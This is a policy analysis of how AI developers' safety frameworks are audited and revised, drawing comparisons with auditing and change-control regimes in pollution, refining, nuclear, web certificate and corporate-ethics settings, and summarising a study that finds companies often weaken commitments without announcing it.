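No developer has therefore been audited under the law. Congress might override the audit requirement before any developer is audited, because the preemption in the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers outside audits.

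With a legal duty in place, Tarn could not cancel an audit it expected to go badly. But an annual audit comes too late to stop a revision. If Tarn's auditor reported every December, Tarn could raise its threshold in January, release the model the same week and sell it for eleven months before the auditor reported the change. And an auditor who checked only whether Tarn had followed its framework would find no violation, because the release met the revised threshold.

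Requiring a yearly audit also doesn't settle how independent the auditor will be. American companies normally choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. If Tarn hired its safety auditor the same way, it could favor firms with a reputation for being easy to work with, and an auditor who gave Tarn a failing report might lose the contract. The auditor cannot fine Tarn or stop a release, so her findings would also need to reach somebody who could act on them. Reporting only to Tarn's board would give the directors better information, but they approved the new threshold. Sending the report to the state as well would give its lawyers evidence they could use in court.

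### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is good evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, though it comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit to its pollution regulator, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

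The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, and the rest moved to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- A second team went back and remeasured a random sample of the auditors' readings, about a fifth of them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

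Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent teams measured the same kind of pollution and found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors were choosing a passing number instead of measuring.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the changes were tested together, the trial can't show precisely how much each one contributed.

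METR's work at Anthropic has some of these features. METR took no payment apart from free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. That removes the most obvious problem with the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic also says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they evaluate.

However, Anthropic chose METR, whereas the plants in the new system could not choose who reviewed them. Even a reviewer that does not need a company's money may need its permission to do another review. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and received a job offer. The person declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

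Nobody repeated METR's analysis either. In Gujarat, a second team could take another sample from the same chimney, but a second team could repeat METR's work only if Anthropic showed it the same confidential data. Without such a check, outsiders cannot tell a careful reviewer from a lenient one, and a careful reviewer gets little reward for the extra effort.

Illinois's audits will resemble Gujarat's old system if developers hire and pay their own auditors and nobody rechecks the work. To get the new system, a state would need somebody to keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them at random, collect the fees and recheck a sample of their work. Brundage and colleagues' auditor of auditors could do this, and perhaps so could the audit framework California enacted in 2026. Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from, and few organizations know how to evaluate a frontier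 model. Brundage and colleagues count this shortage among the most urgent problems.

The trial is weaker evidence for the larger claim that reviewers can replace a regulator, because Gujarat had one throughout. The auditors' reports went to an agency that could order a plant to close or have its electricity cut off. The worst polluters, which were the most likely to face those penalties, cut their pollution most. More truthful audits seem to have worked because the regulator could use them to decide which plants to look at. The trial did not test whether they would have changed anything without a regulator.

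### Embedded reviewers

Anthropic has since given METR a more permanent place in the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised "employee-like access" for outside evaluators, who would verify that the company kept its safety commitments. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The arrangement began in October. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff had received company hardware, desks and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analyses. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio. It and other companies have promised the White House that they will work with outside auditors or evaluators.

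Shortly before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it reviews, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

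The objection that reviewers lack authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't make its supervisor leave, and the supervisor's agency can close the bank. METR can publish, and it can tell the public if Anthropic withdraws its access. That would embarrass Anthropic, which has publicly emphasized outside scrutiny, especially now that it has shareholders to reassure. But the threat of embarrassment would put less pressure on a developer that had never invited reviewers in.

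The criticism of METR's independence is a fair warning, but the record so far suggests that METR doesn't simply do what Anthropic wants. Its staff said publicly that one risk report didn't support its conclusion and that the next one understated a key number. An embedded team would also be well placed to read draft policy revisions, but somebody would have to add that task to the job Amodei described, which is verifying that a company keeps its commitments.

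The table applies the five parts to the voluntary reviews and to a yearly audit required by law.

| Part | Voluntary review, as at Anthropic | Annual audit required by law |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The developer's current policy, which it can replace | The same, unless the law or the auditor holds the developer to an earlier version or an outside standard |
| Screening test | None for revisions so far, though a reviewer could easily apply one | None before a revision takes effect, if the auditor comes once a year |
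| Prior approval | None | None |
| Inspection | Deep, but the developer can refuse requests and redact the results | Regular, and the developer cannot call it off |
| Sanction | Bad publicity | Whatever penalty the state attaches, since the auditor has none |

### Sanctions from customers and insurers

Private bodies might be able to fill the last row. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defense. They also want insurers to have clear rules on whether policies cover harm from AI. An insurer that covered Tarn could require a clean audit and notice of any weaker threshold, and could raise the premium or cancel the policy if Tarn adopted one.

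A contract of this kind would fix the baseline, because Tarn could not rewrite the insurer's copy of its framework. It could also require prior approval, if the policy lapsed whenever Tarn weakened a safeguard without the insurer's consent. Its effect on Tarn would depend on how badly Tarn needed the cover. With $400 million to gain from an early launch, Tarn might go without insurance for a few months, unless a law or a major customer required it. Insurers also worry mainly about the claims they will have to pay, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any policy would cover.

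An insurer or a customer also cannot make a developer hand over evidence about risks to other people. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation, wants Congress to subpoena the company for the unredacted report.

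## How change control has fared in industries without licenses

A license gives a regulator power over an activity, but an owner, an insurer or a company that controls access to customers can also have that power. Several industries control or report changes to their commitments under rules that don't depend on a license. If change control works in any of them, a license is not necessary, and whatever replaces it there might also work for AI developers.

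### The Richmond refinery fire

American refineries and chemical plants hold environmental permits, but no federal safety regulator licenses them. Instead, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has since 1992 required them to follow a procedure called management of change, under its standard *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (eCFR).

Under OSHA's rules, the employer writes the change-control procedure. Before making any change other than a like-for-like replacement, the employer must consider the technical reasons for it, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last, and who has to authorize it. The employer also compiles the baseline, a file on the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment, and updates it after each change. OSHA does not specify which findings should stop a change, and the person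 who authorizes the change works for the employer.

On August 6, 2012, a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. A cloud of vapor engulfed 19 employees and caught fire. They all escaped, but about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, studied the accident. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) describes how Chevron had reviewed the pipe six years before the fire.

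Chevron's staff had recommended replacing the whole line with more corrosion-resistant steel. In 2006, the company reviewed the proposal under its management of change process and narrowed it to a small section. The 52-inch piece that later burst stayed in service. Another pipe in the same unit failed from the same kind of corrosion in January 2007 and caused a fire. Chevron then told the county that it had upgraded the unit's piping, although it had replaced only the piece that failed.

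State inspectors issued citations after the 2012 fire, but none for narrowing the review. The rule required Chevron to carry out a review, and Chevron had done so. The investigators called management of change "essentially an activity-based requirement", meaning a company can comply by completing the task, whatever the result.

Nobody outside Chevron could have rejected the 2006 decision. Companies did not have to send their hazard analyses to the state regulator, which had no authority to accept or reject them. The regulator also had too few technical experts and paid its staff much less than Chevron paid their counterparts. At the federal level, OSHA expanded its refinery inspections after an explosion in Texas killed 15 people in 2005, then dropped the program for lack of resources, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

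California proposed fining Chevron just under $1 million for the Richmond refinery fire. The company earned about $26 billion the year of the fire. Rafael Moure-Eraso, chairman of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, said in the agency's *CSB Releases Board Approved Regulatory Report on Chevron Refinery Fire* (2014) that companies "have a default right to operate" and face penalties when accidents happen or regulators notice some other problem. AI developers in California are in much the same position.

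In a May 2014 report, the investigators recommended a "safety case" system like the British one, which would have moved refineries closer to licensing. Under such a system, a company has to show the regulator that it has reduced its risks as far as is reasonably practicable. In the version it approved in November, the board instead asked California to strengthen its existing rules. The board also proposed giving workers' safety representatives the legal authority to stop unsafe work, which would let someone other than management refuse a dangerous change. California adopted stricter refinery rules in 2017, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *California Refinery Safety* calls the state's actions a model for the country.

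Some evidence suggests that a safety case would have worked better, but it is not conclusive. Offshore oil and gas leaks fell in Britain and Norway under safety-case systems, but other things changed there too. American refineries had 234 reportable accidents between 2000 and 2010, more than any other industry, although they made up only about 1 percent of the facilities in a federal accident-prevention program. But refineries are dangerous places, so that comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a license. The 2006 review is better evidence because it shows a company following every step of change control and still leaving the corroded pipe in place.

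### Nuclear sites that the government owns

The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and plants that design and build America's nuclear weapons. Companies and universities run them under contract. Most of these sites have no NRC license, and DOE sets their nuclear safety rules itself.

DOE's rules for changes at its nuclear facilities closely resemble 10 CFR 50.59, which covers commercial reactors. Each DOE facility has a safety basis, a set of documents that analyzes its hazards and lists the controls on them. According to eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*, a contractor may not start up a new facility or a major modification until DOE has approved the safety basis. Smaller changes go through a screening process, described in FindLaw's *Unreviewed safety question process*. DOE must approve the contractor's screening procedure. The contractor needs DOE's consent before any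 action that raises a safety question DOE has not reviewed, and must send DOE a summary of its screening decisions every year. Commercial reactor operators send theirs only every 24 months.

DOE therefore has a baseline, a screening test and prior approval without issuing a license. Its power comes from owning the sites and paying the contractors that run them. It can fine a contractor, reduce its fee or hire a different one. Under the law reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Prohibition and report on bonuses to contractors operating defense nuclear facilities*, it must consider a contractor's safety record before paying a performance bonus.

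An accident in February 2014 shows that the system can miss a dangerous change but can also impose heavy penalties. Workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory packed nitrate waste into drums with an absorbent. Experts had recommended an inorganic cat litter, but somebody had revised the written procedure to call for an organic one. The wheat-based litter reacted with the waste, and a drum burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, which then closed for almost three years. The laboratory contractor lost about 90 percent of its fee for the year and its chance to extend the contract, and DOE needed no court's approval for either penalty. A new operator took over in 2018.

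But an owner wants production as well as safety, and DOE can rewrite its own requirements. It can change federal regulations only after public notice and comment, but it can change its "orders" internally. In *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, Brumfiel (2026) reported for NPR that DOE had revised more than a dozen orders for a program of experimental commercial reactors and had shared the new versions with the companies it was regulating, but not with the public.

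DOE's revisions cut over 750 pages from its orders, about two-thirds of the total. DOE replaced a prohibition on most radioactive discharges into public sewers with wording that companies "should" avoid them. It also dropped a requirement to assign an engineer to each critical safety system. DOE published the new orders only after NPR had reported on them, according to Michigan Public (2026).

Both DOE and the NRC have moved to drop a safety principle that requires operators to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, not just below the legal limit. Some experts think regulators have applied it too strictly, so dropping it may be defensible. DOE had begun removing it from the unpublished orders by August 2025, months before the energy secretary approved the change in a memo. The NRC published its proposal in July 2026, and members of Congress could question it before it took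 effect, as they did in a September letter from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026).

DOE then revised the orders for its laboratories and weapons plants. In a letter the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in November, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones. They asked DOE's inspector general whether contractors had proposed or drafted any of the new wording. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) gives a count of about 58, including 34 in the lab's contract.

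The Department of Energy said in *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026) that it had worked with laboratory leaders, acted on decades of outside recommendations and preserved strong oversight. That may be true, but an owner can also agree with its contractors to relax the rules it tells them to follow.

In 1988, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check on DOE. The board can advise DOE but cannot give it orders. The law entitles it to prompt and unfettered access to the sites and their records. But in a July 2026 report to Congress, the board listed eight requests that DOE had explicitly refused in six months and said its access problems were the worst in its history (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

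One refusal concerned Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. DOE had approved requests to permanently exempt two projects there from the federal safety-basis rules. The board asked for the technical reviews behind the exemptions, and DOE replied that they were for internal purposes only. The board had also failed to get many of the draft safety rules that DOE was revising. In April, Lee, the board's only remaining member, had asked the energy secretary to grant the outstanding requests or formally deny them, but the secretary did not reply (Lee 2026).

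The board is also short of members. It should have five and needs three for a quorum, which it lost in January 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. A congressional watchdog warned that after a year without a quorum the board could offer only nonbinding advice, the Spokesman-Review reported. In late November 2026 the board still lacked full access to DOE's site in Nevada (Neugeboren 2026, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*).

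DOE's experience is good evidence that an owner can run change control over its contractors without a license. It also suggests that outside reviewers may have little power. DOE refused information to a board with a statutory right to it, and the board could do little except tell the public. METR had the same limited recourse with Anthropic, which could legally redact its findings.

### Reactor operators who inspect one another

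After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), though no law required it. INPO writes performance standards, and teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years to check how well it meets the standards. The visitors know how a plant works and what its managers might try to hide. INPO keeps its findings confidential, which helps plant staff speak frankly but prevents the public from checking the findings.

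Operators take part in INPO because an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. A federal scheme for compensating victims also makes them share the cost of a large accident anywhere in the country. According to a paper held by the NRC, this shared danger is why the industry gave INPO so much authority to press individual members for change. Chief executives also hear how their plants compare with others, and few want to have the worst one.

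But INPO cannot shut a plant, and it operates alongside a regulator that can. Even its influence through insurance depends partly on licensing, because the NRC requires each reactor site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance to stabilize and clean up the site after an accident. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited is the only company that provides this insurance, and it covers essentially all property at American nuclear utilities, according to the ratings agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024).

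The utilities own their insurer, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who scorns the NRC and admires INPO, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If so, an operator that left INPO would risk losing the insurance its NRC license requires, and the insurer's pressure to stay would come partly from a public rule.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how the two bodies work together. INPO criticized its management for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the utility's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's top two executives left. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO, Joseph Rees concluded that its influence depended on the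 NRC's backing. INPO may well be the better inspector, but every plant it visits is licensed, so its record cannot establish that peer review works without licensing.

### Removing a company from the web's list of trusted names

Web browsers are a purer example of private power. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document showing that the site controls the bank's web address. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If one issues a criminal a certificate for the bank's address, the criminal can impersonate the bank.

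No American regulator licenses certificate authorities, but the makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of the ones they trust. A browser warns visitors away from sites that use certificates from an authority missing from its list, so customers have little reason to buy from that authority.

The baseline has two layers, as it does under the EU Code. Browser makers and authorities vote on common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, and browser makers can add their own. Each authority also publishes a statement of how it works. It may revise the statement without anyone's approval, but must number each new version and record it in a dated changelog entry. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also requires authorities to keep old versions available.

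A certificate authority's statement of its own practices binds it more tightly than a safety framework binds an AI developer. If an authority finds that it issued certificates in breach of the statement, it normally has five days to revoke them, even if the mistake was harmless. Outside auditors review each authority every year. Authorities also record nearly all their certificates in public logs, so anyone can look for errors that the auditors missed.

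In March 2024 one authority, Entrust, learned that more than 20,000 of its certificates lacked a required piece of information. Entrust argued that the omission did not affect security and was slow to revoke the certificates. On June 27, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. The ban took effect that November, and Mozilla followed. Early in 2025 Entrust sold this part of its business to a competitor.

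Google left Entrust's existing certificates valid until they expired, so websites had months to find another supplier. A regulator reluctant to shut down an AI developer completely could likewise block its new models and leave its existing models running.

Browsers do not approve changes to a certificate authority's own statement in advance, and the system seems to work without this step. This is possible because mistakes are visible, the common rules are precise, and browsers can remove an authority without a lawsuit. Websites can also switch suppliers easily, since one authority's certificates do the same job as another's. One drawback is that Google answers to no voter for these decisions and runs a certificate authority of its own.

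### Reporting changes to a code of ethics

American law on company ethics codes has almost the same design as SB 53. In 1999 the board of Enron, an energy company, waived its code of conduct to let its chief financial officer run partnerships that did business with Enron. Those partnerships helped to hide Enron's debts until the company collapsed in 2001.

Section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a public company to disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its senior financial officers and, if it has none, to explain why. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended the rule to chief executives. The company writes the code and can change it without anyone's consent. It must report an amendment within four business days, either on its website or in a public filing under Item 5.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K.

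The deadline is much shorter than SB 53's. The company must describe the amendment but does not have to justify it. "Technical, administrative or other non-substantive" amendments are exempt, and the company initially decides which ones qualify.

The SEC's rule also covers waivers, which are decisions to let a particular officer depart from the code. These include "implicit waivers", in which a company learns that an executive has materially departed from the code and does nothing within a reasonable time. SB 53 has no direct equivalent. Under a similar rule for AI, Tarn would have to report that its testers had given novices two hours with the model instead of the promised two days, if its managers knew and did nothing.

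The available evidence on the rule's effect is discouraging. In *Placebo Ethics* (2010), Usha Rodrigues and Mike Stegemoller found that companies rarely reported waivers, even though other filings revealed dealings between companies and their executives of the kind that had worried Congress. A company can avoid needing a waiver by writing a permissive code, such as one that allows any conflict of interest that a board committee has approved.

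That study is mainly about waivers, and there seems to be little research on whether reporting amendments has stopped companies from weakening their codes. Prompt notice still helps readers compare the old and new versions, but they can do little to make a company restore the old code beyond selling their shares or voting against directors.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried change control without government power behind it and with little disclosure. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical makers feared strict new laws. In 1988, the industry's American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, which required every member to commit to its principles and to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and process safety.

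In the program's first decade, members assessed their own progress. The program did not require outside audits, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the codes. OSHA and environmental regulators still enforced the law, but nobody enforced the extra promises companies made under the program.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether those promises made a difference in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal inventory of toxic releases to compare about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighting each release by its toxicity and controlling for each facility's size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

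Companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. If some joined because they expected their pollution to become a problem, the program would look worse than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), a study of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They predicted each company's membership from the characteristics of its other plants.

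They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all plants in the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of decline. The estimate relies on the assumption that a company's other plants affect pollution at a given plant only by changing how likely the company is to join. That assumption is debatable, but two studies with different methods found no sign that the program reduced pollution.

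The results for accidents differ from those for pollution. In a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and hurts its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Voluntary promises may therefore work better for AI risks that would damage the developer, such as the theft of its models, than for risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

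The trade association later made the program stricter by requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, with the first round due by the end of 2007. The two pollution studies end before then, so they cannot show whether certification helped. Certification gave the program an inspector, but companies hire and pay their certifiers, the same arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. An auditor who certifies a management system also checks mainly that the company has procedures, as Chevron did in 2006, and that it follows them.

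### Which substitutes exist for AI

The table compares the six cases. Responsible Care appears as it was before certification.

| Case | Who fixes the baseline | Who can refuse a change | Who inspects | What replaces revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants under OSHA's rule | The employer, within a general federal rule | The employer's own managers | OSHA or a state agency, seldom in depth | Fines, often after an accident |
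| DOE nuclear sites | DOE, through regulations, orders and contracts | DOE | DOE, with a safety board that can only advise | Fines, lower fees and loss of the contract |
| INPO's peer reviews | INPO, on top of the NRC's rules | The NRC | Teams that include staff from other plants | Pressure from peers and insurers, with the NRC's power to revoke still in place |
| Certificate authorities | Browser makers and the CA/Browser Forum, above each authority's own statement | Nobody in advance, for changes to an authority's own statement | Auditors, and anyone who reads the public logs | Removal from browsers |
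| Corporate codes of ethics | The company | The company's board | Nobody routinely | SEC penalties for failing to disclose, and investors' reactions |
| Responsible Care | The trade association | Nobody | Nobody from outside | Expulsion, which the association did not use |

DOE and the browser makers show that change control can work without a license. Each can end an organization's business in its field without first winning a lawsuit, a power that largely substitutes for a license. Systems without such a power have a weaker record, although Responsible Care's effect on accidents is an exception.

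The weaker arrangements have the closest counterparts in AI. California and New York have in effect adopted the ethics-code model, with larger penalties and a duty to follow the published text. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul resemble early Responsible Care. METR's visits to Anthropic resemble INPO's visits to reactors, but no regulator can shut Anthropic down if it ignores METR, and no general rule requires AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, does not inspect or grade its members.

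No government owns a leading AI developer, so DOE's approach could apply only through purchasing. Like an insurer, a government department could require in its contract that Tarn get the department's consent before weakening its framework. But the department could privately agree to a weaker framework if it wanted the new model quickly.

The European Commission's power to order a model off the market is the closest equivalent in AI to removal from a browser, although the Commission must follow a legal procedure and its power covers only Europe. Private companies could do something similar worldwide, because developers depend on a few cloud providers for computing power and on app stores to reach many of their users. Any of these companies could refuse to serve a developer that secretly weakened its framework.

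None of them appears to have made that a condition of service. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing, but they also build their own models and have invested in other developers, so they would be judging their rivals or their own investments. They would also find violations harder to spot, because a shortened safety test may be known only to the people who ran it, whereas a faulty certificate is in a public log.

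## How developers have revised their frameworks when no one approves the text

Outsiders rarely learn when a developer shortens a safety test, but anyone with old copies of a framework can see how its promises have changed. By September 2026, seven developers had published at least two versions of their frameworks. None needed outside consent to revise them, so comparing the versions shows how companies change a baseline they control.

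Zhu (2026) compared versions of the frameworks commitment by commitment in *Silent Revision*. When companies changed an existing promise, they usually weakened it, and they usually didn't explain exactly what had changed.

### How Zhu counted

Louis Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks (43 files) and nine related documents. Zhu also collected whatever each company had published to explain its revisions, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

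Version numbers did not reliably identify the text, because companies had replaced nine of the files without changing the number. Most of those edits were trivial, but in one file Meta had narrowed its whole framework so that it no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones.

Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether it "must" do something or only "may". A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

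- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly it binds the company;
- what the company will disclose;
- what follows from a given result.

Rewording a sentence is material only if it changes the sentence's force, as replacing "will" with "may" does. Zhu counts a commitment as weakened if an edit strengthens it in one respect and weakens it in another.

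For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn by reading only the company's explanation. A change is *announced* if that reader would know that this commitment had moved and in which direction. It is *partly announced* if the company pointed to the right group of commitments without giving the direction or substance of the change. Otherwise it is *silent*. Let *A*, *P* and *S* be the number of changes of each kind, and let *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*. Zhu calculates two rates:

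strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*  lenient rate = *S* / *M*

The strict rate treats a partly announced change as silent, and the lenient rate does not.

Anthropic's largest revision took its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to version 3.0 in February 2026. Zhu found 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The rate of unannounced changes is 67 percent on a strict count, which includes the partly announced changes, and 31 percent on a lenient count, which includes only the silent ones.

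One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another change, to the timing of risk assessments, was only partly announced. The old policy had required a full assessment whenever a model represented a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic announced that it would now publish risk reports every three to six months, but its explanation of the revision, which ran to more than 14,000 words, did not mention that it had dropped the old trigger.

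| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
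| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four revisions were xAI's. Zhu found no explanation for any of them, so they have no rate. One replaced a numerical limit on how often xAI's model could give dishonest answers in a standard test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

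### Which way the promises moved

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 percent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share stays between 67 and 78 percent if any one company is excluded.

Zhu counted 536 commitments in the earlier versions, and a single revision weakened, removed or moved 43 percent of them. Only nine of the 69 commitments in Anthropic's version 2.2 reached version 3.0 without a material change.

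The 75 percent figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If all of them counted as strengthenings, weakenings would make up 48 percent of all changes. The figure also gives every change equal weight, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six counts as much as Anthropic's decision to drop a promise to pause training. The figure therefore can't show that frameworks have become weaker overall. It does show that developers usually weaken existing promises when they edit them, and a baseline is supposed to protect existing promises.

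Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings on the strict reading, at 70 percent compared with 52 percent. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies apparently referred to weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but described the weakenings less precisely.

There is no sign that SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60 percent for the three revisions completed before that date and 67 percent for the five completed afterward. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but a fall in the rate would have been surprising, because California asks developers to justify a material change and a company can do that without listing its edits.

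The format of the explanation may matter more. For five of its eight revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked. Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that its redline showed all five material changes. A reader with only the two written summaries would have missed two of them. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0.

### How far to trust the numbers

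Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and different versions of Claude did the reliability checks. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases. Anthropic's policies account for 165 of the 392 changes in the table, so a check by people unconnected to the company would be valuable, and Zhu has released the data needed for one.

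The coders agreed closely on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They agreed much less on whether a change was announced or only partly announced. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, two additional Claude models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how specific a hint has to be to count.

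The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If announcing any change in a section of a framework counts as announcing the whole section, the strict rate drops to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. Nobody has calculated the same rates for other industries, so 64 percent may be normal for documents that companies write about themselves.

None of this shows why a company left a change off its list. The people who write the list may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual sentences. Zhu thinks this could explain why omissions are common, but not why companies omit changes that weaken the framework more often than other changes.

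### Why Anthropic loosened its policy

The best-known commitment that Anthropic dropped in version 3.0 was its promise to pause, which it had already softened once. In the first version, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them if its safety procedures fell behind. In version 2.0, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of that change in Anthropic's explanation at the time.

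Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP still promised to pause training in some circumstances. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It can end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update so far.

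This time Anthropic was open about the rewrite and gave three reasons for it (Anthropic, 2026). One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

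Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. It had expected that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but its own uncertainty made the evidence unpersuasive. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

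Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. Instead, it separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also added nonbinding public safety goals, on which it will grade itself, and the regular risk reports that METR later reviewed.

*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means stopping work, everyone at the company has a reason to hope that the model hasn't crossed it.

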